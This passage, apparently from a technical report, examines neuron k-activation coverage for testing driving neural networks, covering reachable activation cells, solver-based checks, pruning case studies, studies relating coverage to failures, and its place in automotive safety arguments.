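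In the second layer, neuron 1 can be on only if y is positive, which also switches neuron 2 on and neuron 3 off. Neurons 2 and 3 can never be on together. These constraints again leave only 9 of the 12 pair cells reachable. The cell with neurons 2 and 3 both off is reachable only when y is exactly zero, so a random sample of inputs would almost never fill it. A team would have to decide whether to count such a cell.

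### How many activation patterns a network can produce

For a network with one hidden layer, geometry gives the number of possible patterns. Each neuron switches at a boundary in the input space, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, cite the standard result for m neurons and n inputs. Unless some boundaries happen to be parallel or meet in unusual ways, the number of patterns is

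(m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose n).

For the three neurons with one input, this gives 1 + 3 = 4, as in the table above. A layer of 256 neurons has 257 patterns with one input, 32,897 with two and 2,796,417 with three. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is 2ᵐ and every pattern is possible. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 inputs, so the formula excludes nothing for a first layer of 256 neurons. (It allows inputs of any size, however. Pixel values have a fixed range, and if a neuron's boundary lies outside that range, the neuron has the same state for every image.)

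Any k neurons in such a layer form a small layer of their own, so the same formula gives the highest possible neuron k-activation:

| Inputs | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 3 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two inputs, 256 neurons can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁵⁶ conceivable patterns, yet they can fill every pair cell. A low pattern count therefore does not show that pair cells are unreachable.

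In a deeper network, a neuron's boundary can bend wherever a neuron in an earlier layer switches, so the neuron can switch on and off several times along a straight line. The largest possible number of patterns therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average for networks with random weights is much smaller. If a network has N neurons in total and n inputs, with N at least as large as n, the expected number of patterns per unit of input volume is at most (T × N)ⁿ / n!. T is a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons' sums change with the input and how tightly their biases cluster. The number of layers does not appear in the formula.

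In a network with one input, for example, a neuron's sum has to cross zero many times to create many patterns. This requires either steep slopes or slopes and constants that fit together precisely. Neither is likely with random weights, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that both are hard to learn.

Hanin and Rolnick's experiments support this. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task for which many patterns should be useful. For 96 neurons and two inputs, the theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 patterns, and training changed the number by no more than a small factor. The counts for networks trained on MNIST digits were also close to the predictions, but they counted patterns only along lines and planes through the input space. Across all 784 pixels, the bound for 96 neurons is 2⁹⁶, so it excludes no pattern.

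A later comparison also found counts far below the theoretical maximum. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) gives estimates of the number of linear regions, the parts of the input space in which a network computes a single linear function:

| Depth | Neurons per layer | Estimated regions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 551 | 247,000 |
| 2 | 128 | 4,399 | 66 million |
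| 4 | 32 | 934.5 | 60.5 billion |
| 4 | 128 | 7,062.5 | 4.36 quadrillion |

With 128 neurons per layer, doubling the depth multiplied the estimate by 1.6 and the bound by 66 million.

Counts of linear regions from different papers are not always comparable. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of the term in the literature, and their small network has three to seven regions depending on the definition. None of these counts shows which pair cells are reachable.

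### How a solver checks a cell

To find out whether a particular cell is reachable, an engineer can have a solver search for an input that fills it. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, describe an encoding that suits this purpose:

1. The program sets the permitted range of the input, for example 0 to 1 for every pixel.
2. For each neuron, a linear equation sets the weighted sum equal to the output minus the shortfall, which is the amount by which the sum lies below zero.
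3. Each neuron also has a variable z that must be 0 or 1. If z is 1, the constraints force the shortfall to be zero; if z is 0, they force the output to be zero.

For the cell "neuron 17 on, neuron 40 off", the program fixes z at 1 for neuron 17 and at 0 for neuron 40. It also requires neuron 17's sum to be above zero, because the encoding alone would allow a neuron with a sum of exactly zero to count as on. The cell is reachable if the solver finds an input that satisfies all the constraints, and unreachable if the solver proves that none exists. DeepCT uses similar constraints to generate test images.

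In the example with one input, the cell with neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on requires x to be both at most 0 and above 1, and the solver detects the contradiction immediately. In a deeper layer, the sums depend on which earlier neurons are on, which the cell doesn't specify. With 100 earlier neurons, there could be up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider. Solvers avoid most of this work by first letting z take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. If this looser problem has no solution, they can discard a whole group of combinations together.

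If the states of all the neurons are given, a program can check in polynomial time whether some input produces them. But if the earlier states are left open, deciding whether even a single neuron in the second hidden layer can ever be on is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. This is because any 3-SAT problem can be turned into such a network. Each variable becomes a pixel between 0 and 1. Neurons in the first layer compute how far each pixel is from 0 or 1 and how far each clause is from being true. A neuron in the second layer subtracts suitable multiples of these amounts from 0.5, so that it is on for some image exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

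Stargalla and colleagues prove related results for whole networks. Counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, and deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one linear region is NP-hard. An extended version of their paper nevertheless lists more than a dozen works with algorithms for enumerating or counting regions, including two from 2026.

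These are worst cases, and many cells are easy to check because the data already fills them. Serra and colleagues used this to look for neurons that never change state, which is the same as finding the unreachable cells at k = 1. They first ran the training images through the network and recorded every state that occurred. The solver then searched for inputs that produced the remaining states until it could prove that no others were possible. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this was a median of 183 times faster than an earlier method.

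Serra and colleagues applied the method to fully connected networks with two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100, and said that it would not work for very large networks. Extending the method to pairs would require a variable for each empty pair cell, similar to the variables for missing scenarios in the search over operating conditions.

Newer solvers can handle larger networks, but mostly for narrower questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems for networks with as few as about 100 parameters and as many as 138 million. The problems for the largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, concerned changes to a given photograph, some to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. For two small vision transformers, each input value could change by at most 1/255,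 and the solver had 100 seconds per problem.

Checking whether a cell is reachable means considering every possible image, not just those close to one photograph. The figure of 138 million parameters therefore doesn't show how large a network a solver could handle when identifying reachable cells. It is also the size of a network in a problem the organisers set, whether or not any solver finished it in time.

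Some cells in a realistic network will probably remain undecided. Suppose again that the data fills 90,000 of a layer's 130,560 pair cells, for an uncorrected score of 68.9 percent. The solver finds inputs for another 8,000 cells, proves that 20,000 are unreachable and runs out of time on the other 12,560. The number of reachable cells is then between 98,000 and 110,560, so the corrected score is between 81.4 and 91.8 percent. The lower figure is safer to report, because treating undecided cells as unreachable would let a team raise its score by giving the solver less time.

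### Pixel arrays and camera images

A solver that can choose every pixel freely may return an image that looks like noise. Such an image shows that the network can produce the combination, but it does not show that the data lacks a scene, because no camera on a car would record it. The choice of denominator therefore changes what a full score means:

| Cells in the denominator | What a score of 100 percent would require |
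|---|---|
| all combinations | every combination, including impossible ones |
| reachable by some array of pixels | combinations that may occur only for noise |
| reachable by a real camera image | combinations that may occur only outside the intended use, such as in a photograph of a kitchen |
| reachable by a camera image within the intended use | every combination that the car could encounter |

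Only the last denominator can support a claim that the driving data is complete, because with the others, empty cells may be combinations that no driving scene produces. Even then, the claim would be only about neuron combinations, since a layer that does not distinguish snow from a dry road could reach 100 percent without a snowy image.

No one can calculate this denominator exactly, because there is no mathematical description of all the images that a car's camera could record. Simple restrictions are far too loose. For handwritten digits, Serra and colleagues limited the sum of all pixel values to the range in their data, 15 to 320, out of a possible 0 to 784. This shortened the average running time by 17.7 percent in cases where the solver finished, but random noise with a total brightness in that range would still satisfy the limit.

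A more promising approach places an image generator before the network. Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark in which a generator produces camera images of a vehicle ahead from the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. Another benchmark connects a generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the environment. Neither benchmark measures neuron coverage, but a solver could use the same arrangement to search for a cell. The search would be over four or five numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and any solution would correspond to an image the generator can produce.

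However, the generator also learns from data. If that data contains no snow, the generator may be unable to produce it, and cells that only snowy images fill would appear unreachable. Removing those cells from the denominator would raise the coverage score and hide the missing scenario, much as a mistaken constraint does in a table of labelled conditions. A generator can also produce images that no camera would record, which would leave irrelevant cells in the denominator.

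A team could also run a large pool of unlabelled images from its cars through the network. Any cell that these images fill is reachable in use, so if the training data leaves it empty, the team can look at the images to see what is missing. But the pool may also have gaps, so a cell it leaves empty may still be reachable on the road.

A team can safely remove a cell from the denominator only if a solver has proved that no array of pixels can reach it, because then no camera image can reach it either. The remaining denominator is probably still too large, which makes the score too low, but removing these cells cannot exclude any driving situation.

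### Two projects that read low coverage as spare capacity

In 2020, Sahu and colleagues reported on two projects in which developers used neuron k-activation while building a network. They describe the metric as a measure of how completely the test set covers a layer, but when coverage was low, both teams concluded that the network was larger than necessary.

The company Ubotica trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye, and measured coverage in a layer of 512 neurons at several points during training. The table shows the results for images of eyes with the disease. The number of neurons that changed state follows from the score at k = 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

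| Epoch | Neurons that changed state | Filled pair cells | Score at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 188,987 | 36.1% |
| 20 | 344 | 336,990 | 64.4% |
| 40 | 275 | 288,822 | 55.2% |
| 60 | 223 | 257,012 | 49.1% |
| 80 | 95 | 181,143 | 34.6% |
| 110 | 88 | 176,847 | 33.8% |

The scores for healy eyes similarly rose from 36.4 percent to 58.8 percent at epoch 20, then fell to 34.9 percent at the end. Sahu and colleagues attributed the rise to features the network learned from the retinal images, and the fall to the network unlearning features from ImageNet, the collection of everyday photographs used for its initial training. They report no experiment that tests this explanation.

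The team inferred from the low final coverage that fewer neurons would be enough. It removed channels in steps of 2 percent, starting with those that most often output zero, and trained the network for ten epochs after each step. With 74 percent pruned, the network took less than half as long per prediction, and its overall accuracy fell only from 77.0 to 76.9 percent.

Accuracy on images with the disease fell from 63.0 to 59.1 percent, or 39 more missed cases per 1,000. Pruning may not account for all of this, since accuracy for less heavily pruned versions ranged from 57.9 to 64.0 percent without a steady decline. The drop doesn't show in overall accuracy, which also includes healthy eyes, for which accuracy rose slightly.

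In the tunnel project, the company ISSD used the object detector YOLOv3 to find pedestrians and stationary vehicles in surveillance camera footage. Few neurons were active for either class, and the team again concluded that pruning would be a good next step. Sahu and colleagues report no results from pruning this network.

This reading conflicts with the idea that empty cells represent missing scenarios. Between epochs 20 and 110, the number of filled cells in the retinal network fell by about 160,000, although Sahu and colleagues mention no change in the images. If each empty cell represented a missing kind of image, the data would have lost many kinds of image during training, even if no images were removed.

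The two readings also lead to opposite actions when a neuron never switches on. An engineer concerned about completeness would look for images that activate it, while one concerned about spare capacity would remove it. In the final retinal network, 424 of the 512 neurons never changed state on images with the disease, and more than 99 percent of the empty cells involved at least one of them. Removing those 424 neurons would leave 15,312 pair cells, of which the same images fill 12,547, so the score would rise from 33.8 to 81.9 percent.

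Pruning is harmless if no input can ever change the neuron's state, since a simpler network can then compute exactly the same outputs. Serra and colleagues used their solver to find such neurons, but found very few in networks trained without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They also tried a quicker method that assumes a neuron is constant if its state never changes on the training images. This applied to between 32 and 42 percent of neurons on average, depending on the data set, and only about one percent of those changed state on the test images. (These averages include networks trained with regularisation, so they do not show how many of the neurons were truly constant.)

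That result supports pruning for images like those in the training data. It provides little evidence about missing scenarios, because the test images came from the same collections and probably had the same gaps. Sahu and colleagues note that snow and haze can affect cameras near the tunnels' entrances and exits. If the images used to measure coverage came only from the middle of a tunnel, a neuron that helped the detector cope with snow could look unnecessary, and pruning it would remove an ability the detector needs for images from the entrance.

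## Whether higher neuron coverage finds more failures

Neuron k-activation could help testers even if combinations of neurons don't correspond to driving scenarios, as long as the images that raise it also tend to expose mistakes. Most research on this question concerns criteria that count neurons one at a time, in small image classifiers. It also relies heavily on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly to change a person's answer but enough to change the network's.

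### DeepCT's test of pair coverage

Ma and colleagues' experiment with DeepCT comes closest to testing neuron k-activation, since their dense coverage uses the same formula. They set k to 2 and measured coverage in all the hidden layers of two fully connected networks that recognise MNIST digits. The first had three hidden layers with 160 neurons in total, and the second had five with 316.

1. They took 1,000 test images that the networks classified correctly and made 10,000 noisy copies of each. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the noise changed each pixel by a random amount of up to 0.15.
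2. For 266 of the 1,000 images, at least one noisy copy fooled one of the networks. They set these images aside.
3. They drew 50 of the remaining 734 images at random. For each one, a solver searched for small changes that would fill empty pair cells, first in the first hidden layer and then in each later one.

The table gives averages per image. The solver's rows are cumulative, so each includes the tests for earlier layers.

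| Network | Tests | Number | Pair coverage | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | random noise | 10,000 | 34.95% | 0% |
| First | solver, layer 1 | 4,073 | 81.56% | 0.29% |
| First | solver, layers 1–2 | 6,768 | 91.98% | 2.17% |
| First | solver, layers 1–3 | 8,032 | 98.23% | 9.91% |
| Second | random noise | 10,000 | 32.56% | 0% |
| Second | solver, layer 1 | 8,547 | 75.10% | 1.87% |
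| Second | solver, layers 1–3 | 13,129 | 99.05% | 8.84% |
| Second | solver, layers 1–5 | 13,351 | 99.21% | 9.98% |

The solver found adversarial examples for all 50 images. Random noise found none because the second step had removed every image on which noise caused an error. On the full set of 1,000 images, noise found errors for 194 in the first network and 178 in the second.

Random noise also barely changed which neurons activated. A single image shows one of the four possible combinations for each pair of neurons, so it scores 25 percent at k = 2. With 10,000 noisy copies, the score rose only to about 35 percent in the first network and 33 percent in the second. In the second network, an average of 73 percent of the pairs showed only one combination, so neither neuron in those pairs ever changed state.

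Changes chosen by a solver can affect the network much more than random changes of the same size, because the solver coordinates them. Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 weights of equal magnitude, one for each pixel. Random changes mostly cancel out in its weighted sum. If every pixel instead changes by 0.15 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum moves about 48 times as far as it typically does under random noise. Such changes may alter the network's answer whether or not they fill an empty cell.

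The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of pair coverage from that of using a solver. Ma and colleagues don't report a fairer comparison, in which the solver would make equally small changes aimed at cells that were already full.

Their figures also suggest that the choice of layer mattered more than the amount of coverage. In the first network, the 4,073 tests for layer 1 brought coverage to 81.56 percent, but only about 12 of them were adversarial examples. The 1,264 tests for layer 3 added six percentage points, and about 650 of them, or half, were adversarial examples. Layer 3 feeds directly into the output, so a change in its neurons is more likely to change the answer.

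All the tests in this experiment are also slightly altered copies of existing digits, so the result doesn't extend to images of new driving scenes.

### How quickly the scores fill up

A coverage criterion can guide testers only while it distinguishes between test sets. Neuron coverage often stops doing so early in testing because a few inputs can activate every neuron, as Sun and colleagues observed.

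A simple calculation shows how much larger values of k help. Suppose every neuron in a layer is on in a fifth of all images, independently of the others. Randomly chosen images would then produce these average scores:

| Images | Neuron coverage | Neuron k-activation, k = 2 | Neuron k-activation, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.6% | 90.4% | 71.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.6% | 93.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

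With 25 images, neuron coverage is almost complete, while the score for triples can still rise. By 1,000 images, all three scores round to 100 percent, and a driving data set may contain millions of images. Real neurons are not independent and some are rarely on, so actual tables fill more slowly. The last cells to fill will then mostly involve rare activations, and an image that fills one may or may not expose an error.

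### Adding coverage to an adversarial attack

The best-known criticism of neuron coverage is *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020). They measured single-neuron coverage at four thresholds in eight networks. Four recognised MNIST digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and two predicted steering angles from Udacity's driving images.

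They generated test images with two standard attacks, which search for small pixel changes that increase the network's error. To raise neuron coverage, they added a term to the attacks that favored spreading activation more evenly across each layer. Varying the settings produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. They calculated how neuron coverage correlated with the attack's success, with how natural the images looked and with how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the possible outputs.

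| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| success of the attack | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| natural appearance | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Higher coverage therefore went with fewer errors more often than with clearly more errors. DeepCT's result seems to conflict with this, but the two experiments compared coverage with different alternatives. DeepCT compared its solver with random noise, which isn't aimed at finding errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues added coverage to a method already designed to find errors, and the added goal could divert the search from them.

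This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence about photographs that a team collects on the road, since nobody gives up errors for coverage when collecting them. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation but don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. They warn mainly against making it the objective.

The result also doesn't transfer directly to k = 2. The added term pulls every neuron towards the average activation of its layer, which can switch on neurons that would otherwise stay off. If every neuron were on for every image, neuron coverage would be 100 percent, but neuron k-activation would be 25 percent, because each pair of neurons would show only one of its four on/off combinations. Some of the suites with high neuron coverage may therefore have had low pair coverage, but the study doesn't report it.

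### Retraining on images that raise coverage

Coverage could also be useful if the images that raise it made better training data. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by repeating and extending a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues. The tests used nine models and four image collections, none for driving tasks: handwritten digits, small colour photographs, house numbers and satellite images.

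Yang and colleagues used DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool that alters images in ways such as rotating them, blurring them or changing their brightness. They kept the altered images that a network misclassified and that also raised coverage, added them to the training data in stages, and retrained the network. They found that the quality of the retrained networks did not rise steadily with coverage on any of the measures they used.

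In a second comparison, which isolates coverage better, networks were retrained on misclassified images that either raised coverage or didn't. If coverage identifies especially useful images, the first group should have produced better networks. On eleven measures of quality, the differences had p-values between 0.079 and 0.487, so none was significant at the usual level of 0.05. This result gives a team no reason to prefer the images that raised coverage, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally useful. Some of the measures also describe how visible the alterations were, not how accurate the network was.

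Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with two methods that follow the gradient of the network's error. The gradient methods caused significantly more misclassifications (p < 0.001). However, retraining on the gradient methods' images did not fix the errors that DeepHunter had found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell (p = 0.024). The problem remained when the researchers restricted DeepHunter to simpler alterations, such as changes in brightness and contrast.

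DeepHunter can therefore reveal weaknesses that remain after training against gradient attacks. The comparison did not include a version of the tool that made the same alterations without using coverage, so the alterations alone could explain this result.

Most of the criteria in this study concern single neurons, including neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and two measures of outputs outside the training range. DeepGauge's count of top-k patterns, which records the most active neurons in each layer, is the closest to a combination measure. No criterion counted on-off combinations of neuron pairs, but the comparison between the two groups of misclassified images would work just as well with neuron k-activation.

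### Person detection

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, studied a task closer to driving. They tested YOLOv3 on CrowdHuman, a collection of indoor and outdoor photographs of crowds. They used neuron coverage and two criteria from DeepGauge, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage. Neuron boundary coverage counts neurons whose outputs fall above or below their range in training, while strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it. All three criteria are based on individual neurons rather than combinations of them.

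They first trained a detector on 10,000 images and tested it on unaltered, adversarial and corrupted images. The table shows neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25. Precision is mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. In the corrupted row, it is averaged over the types of corruption.

| Test images | Neuron coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 64.81% | 43.45% |
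| adversarial | 69.27% | 28.71% |
| corrupted | 63.66% | 25.32% |

Performance was worst on the corrupted images, which had the lowest neuron coverage, and almost as bad on the adversarial images, which had the highest. Coverage ranked the image sets in the same order at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, so a tester who chose images by neuron coverage would have ranked the most damaging set last.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues then altered images from a separate set of 5,000. Some alterations were natural, such as changes in contrast, horizontal flips and crops. Others came from Daedalus, an attack that makes a detector report many objects that aren't there. An altered image counted as a bug if precision fell to 60 percent or less of its value on the original image, or to 30 percent or less in a stricter version. In most runs, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original.

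They added the bugs to the training data and retrained the detector. For each kind of alteration, eight retrained detectors used the coverage condition and two did not. The table shows the average improvement in precision, relative to the original detector:

| Alterations in retraining | Test images | With coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural | unaltered | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| natural | adversarial | 60.25% | 63.46% |
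| natural | corrupted | 36.71% | 39.34% |
| adversarial | unaltered | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| adversarial | adversarial | 63.50% | 67.19% |
| adversarial | corrupted | 35.93% | 36.38% |

In five of the six rows, the detectors improved more without the coverage condition. The differences are small, and each average in the last column comes from only two detectors. For natural alterations and adversarial test images, those two improved by 58.34 and 68.58 percent, so a three-point gap between the columns could easily be chance. Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that the retraining improved robustness but the coverage condition was not needed.

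Some of the gain that the table shows after retraining could also come from having more photographs of people, rather than from the alterations made to them. The bugs came from photographs that the original detector had never seen, and the published results include no detector retrained on the same photographs without alterations.

The coverage condition also compares each altered image only with its original, so an altered image can meet the condition by activating more neurons than its original without activating any that the rest of the data had missed.

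This version of the condition could never be met with neuron k-activation, because every image scores exactly 25 percent at k = 2, so an altered image can't score higher than its original. A tester would instead have to check whether the altered image fills a new cell in the table for the whole data set. The finding that coverage added nothing to retraining therefore concerns a use of coverage that has no direct counterpart in neuron k-activation.

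Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) describe the idea that neuron coverage helps uncover failures as a hypothesis borrowed from statement and branch coverage in ordinary software. They altered images in realistic ways and examined how the changes affected both a driving network's neuron coverage and its output.

Measuring neuron coverage and steering together matters because either can change without the other. A shadow across the road might activate new neurons without affecting the steering, while a faded lane marking might change the steering without activating any new neurons. A tester who records only coverage would keep the shadow image and discard the one with the faded marking. A change in steering is also a failure only if the correct steering stayed the same, so the tester still needs to know how the car should have steered.

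### The case for coverage

Several early results favoured neuron coverage. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, Pei and colleagues found that raising coverage tended to make test inputs more varied, and in the DeepGauge experiments, adding adversarial examples to a test set usually raised its coverage. For driving, Tian and colleagues reported that neuron coverage correlated with steering, though very weakly in two of their three networks.

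DeepGauge shows that images known to cause errors can raise coverage, but a tester needs to know whether images that raise coverage are likely to cause errors. Suppose 90 out of 100 adversarial images fill new cells, but so do 5,000 out of 10,000 ordinary images that cause no errors. Adversarial images would then be more likely to fill new cells than ordinary ones, yet fewer than 2 percent of the images that fill new cells would be adversarial.

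Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe two later studies with less favourable results. In 2019, Li and colleagues used natural images and found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of images the network misclassified. Dong and colleagues compared 100 networks on MNIST and CIFAR and found that high coverage did not reliably indicate robustness. They also found that the coverage criteria correlated with one another, so agreement between several criteria is not independent confirmation.

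According to Kim and colleagues, Dola's input distribution coverage, which counts combinations of features in an autoencoder rather than in the tested network, correlates strongly with fault detection. This is one of the more promising results for the general idea of counting combinations, but it doesn't show that combinations of a driving network's own neurons would work as well.

A different defence is that coverage is meant to show how broad the testing was, not to predict the number of errors. Kim and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, a single test that triggers a fault usually covers less code than a broad suite in which every test passes. A test set of only unusual cases might likewise find many errors and still leave most normal driving untested. On this view, a coverage measure can be useful even if it correlates weakly with errors.

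This is a reasonable defence of coverage in general, but it supports neuron k-activation only if filled cells represent a range of situations that matters for driving. An unexecuted line of code is a specific part of the program that nobody has tested, whereas an empty neuron cell may be impossible to fill or may not correspond to anything a driver would recognise.

The link between coverage and errors was still unsettled in 2025. Guo and colleagues, whose survey includes papers published up to April of that year, list the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. *Fuzzing the brain*, which tests networks that control electrical stimulation of the nervous system, notes that neuron activations often don't correlate with meaningful conclusions about outputs. It argues that a useful measure should lead testers to distinct stimulation patterns that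 matter to the body. For a driving network, the equivalent would be distinct manoeuvres, such as braking for a pedestrian or swerving around an obstacle.

### NeuraL Coverage and the 2026 critique

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, condenses each layer's covariance matrix into one number. For a layer with m neurons, the score is

NLC = (sum of the absolute values of all m × m entries) / m².

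The measure then adds the scores of all layers. It uses pairs of neurons rather than single neurons, so it captures how strongly their outputs vary together, but it doesn't record which combinations have occurred.

Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC outperformed earlier criteria at evaluating test sets and at guiding the creation of new tests. Kim and colleagues accept the design of the test-creation experiment, which makes its result one of the stronger positive results for coverage-guided testing. The experiments used image classification, not driving.

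Their first objection, published in 2026, is that the NLC formula is not monotonic. Adding tests should never lower a coverage score, but it can lower NLC. For example, if a neuron outputs +10 for one image and −10 for another, its variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set still contains both original images.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests:

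| Order of the tests | Score after the first two | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| +10 and −10, then +5 and −5 | 100 | 100 |
| +5 and −5, then +10 and −10 | 25 | 62.5 |

Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and recalculated the score for three networks. The lowest score was up to 4.22 percent below the highest on CIFAR-10, and up to 10.42 percent below it on ImageNet. Reordering the same images could therefore change a team's coverage score by about a tenth.

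They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89 percent of the total in every case, because its outputs vary much more than those of other layers. A team would therefore learn almost nothing about an earlier layer from the total. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately.

Neuron k-activation avoids these problems. For a fixed network, a filled cell stays filled, the order of the images makes no difference, and the score can't exceed 100 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute such advantages to discrete rules like thresholds. Yuan and colleagues had criticised these rules for discarding information about the size of the outputs. These properties make neuron k-activation easier to use, but they don't show that it is useful, because a measure with all of them can still fail to find errors.

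The two groups also disagree about how to test fault detection. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion should score adversarial examples higher than ordinary test images, and many existing criteria did. Yuan's group then took 1,000 ordinary images and added adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. They expected these images to score lower than the full set of 10,000 ordinary images, and only NLC gave that result.

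Kim and colleagues object that harmless changes can still move an image close to the point where the network's prediction changes, and that such images may reveal faults in a later version of the network. They checked this with 101 mutants, versions of a network with deliberately inserted faults. The ordinary CIFAR-10 images exposed 44 mutants, and altered versions that kept their original predictions exposed 46. This undermines the assumption that the altered images must be worse, though a difference of two mutants doesn't show that they were better.

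Inserted faults are a useful addition because adversarial examples cover only one kind of failure. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) explain in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that faults can come from the design or implementation of either the data or the model. A driving network that fails on snow because nobody collected snowy images has a data fault, and adding invisible noise to photographs of dry roads is unlikely to reveal it.

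### The missing driving experiment

None of these studies tested neuron k-activation on a driving network. Harel-Canada and colleagues used driving networks but counted single neurons, while Ma and colleagues counted pairs of neurons but used images of handwritten digits. The missing experiment would relate the score at k = 2 or 3 to the number of different driving errors that a set of real road images exposes.

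Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. The researchers choose a trained driving network and fix the layer, the threshold and k in advance.
2. They assemble a large pool of road images that the network has not seen, with correct answers and labels for the operating conditions.
3. They draw many test sets of equal size. Some are random, some maximise neuron k-activation, and some maximise k-projection coverage of the labels.
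4. They count the distinct errors that each set exposes, and repeat the whole procedure with other networks.

The test sets being compared must be the same size because larger sets tend to have higher coverage and contain more errors. If a network fails on 2 percent of images, a random set of 100 contains two failures on average and a random set of 1,000 contains twenty. Coverage and failures would rise together even if images that filled new cells were no more likely to cause errors than other images.

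Counting distinct errors prevents a similar mistake. A camera recording ten frames per second can produce fifty images of the same missed cyclist in five seconds. These should count as one error because fixing the cause would probably fix all fifty.

For a team choosing a measure, the most important comparison is with the sets chosen by labels. Neuron k-activation would be worth computing if it found more errors than random selection, and especially if it found errors that label-based selection missed.

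To test whether neuron k-activation finds missing scenarios, the researchers could train the network without any snowy images and include some in the pool. If 1 percent of the pool showed snow, a random set of 500 images would contain five snowy images on average. If sets of 500 chosen by neuron k-activation regularly contained twenty, that would show that the measure can lead engineers to a scenario missing from the training data. A result of about five would be no better than chance.

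## What the metrics can support in a safety argument

A team that wants to release a driving network must justify the decision, usually with a safety argument that divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The contribution of a coverage score depends on the claim it has to support.

### The diagram for nn-dependability-kit

Cheng and colleagues published such a tree for their toolkit in Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments. Its goals are the claims, its strategies explain how a goal divides into smaller ones, and its solutions are the pieces of evidence at the ends of the branches. The top goal is that the network functions correctly, assuming that no software or hardware fault occurs. Four phases of development and use support it:

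| Phase | Claims | Evidence from the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| data preparation | the labels are correct; the data covers all operating scenarios | k-projection coverage of labelled conditions, with generated test cases, for the second claim |
| training and validation | engineers understand the network's decisions; it is correct often enough, including under different operating scenarios | two measures of which parts of an image an object detector relies on |
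| testing | the network tolerates known disturbances, such as haze; it meets its formal specification | ordinary performance measures, loss of confidence under disturbances, formal verification |
| operation | the network's decisions have support in the training data | activation pattern monitoring |

The text doesn't mention neuron k-activation in any branch. It explains eight numbered solutions, but skips numbers 3 and 4, and a footnote says the diagram may be incomplete.

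The 2020 guideline by Sahu and colleagues places neuron k-activation in the testing phase and coverage of labelled scenarios in data preparation. They reason that tests should cover all paths through software, and that the paths in a neural network correspond to neuron activations. In this guideline, neuron k-activation therefore supports a claim about how thoroughly the tests exercised a layer, which is weaker than a claim that no driving situation is missing.

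The two projects in the guideline did not try out the full argument. Sahu and colleagues chose metrics by talking with the developers instead of following the diagram, and neither project measured scenario coverage. The retinal images had few labels, and the tunnel varied so little that the developers could check its scenarios by hand.

In the 2019 version of their toolkit paper, Cheng and colleagues report that a proprietary version of the toolkit helped improve a component Audi developed for highway manoeuvres. The component was for Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and a person takes over on request. The paper gives no coverage figures for the component, so this use is not evidence that a high coverage score made it safer.

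### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) examined how the standard's first edition applied to neural networks, as the second edition came out in 2018, too late for their review. Part 6, on software, includes structural code coverage, but they considered exhaustive coverage testing inapplicable to neural networks. Automotive experts at their workshops in Sweden confirmed that the standard largely conflicts with how these networks work.

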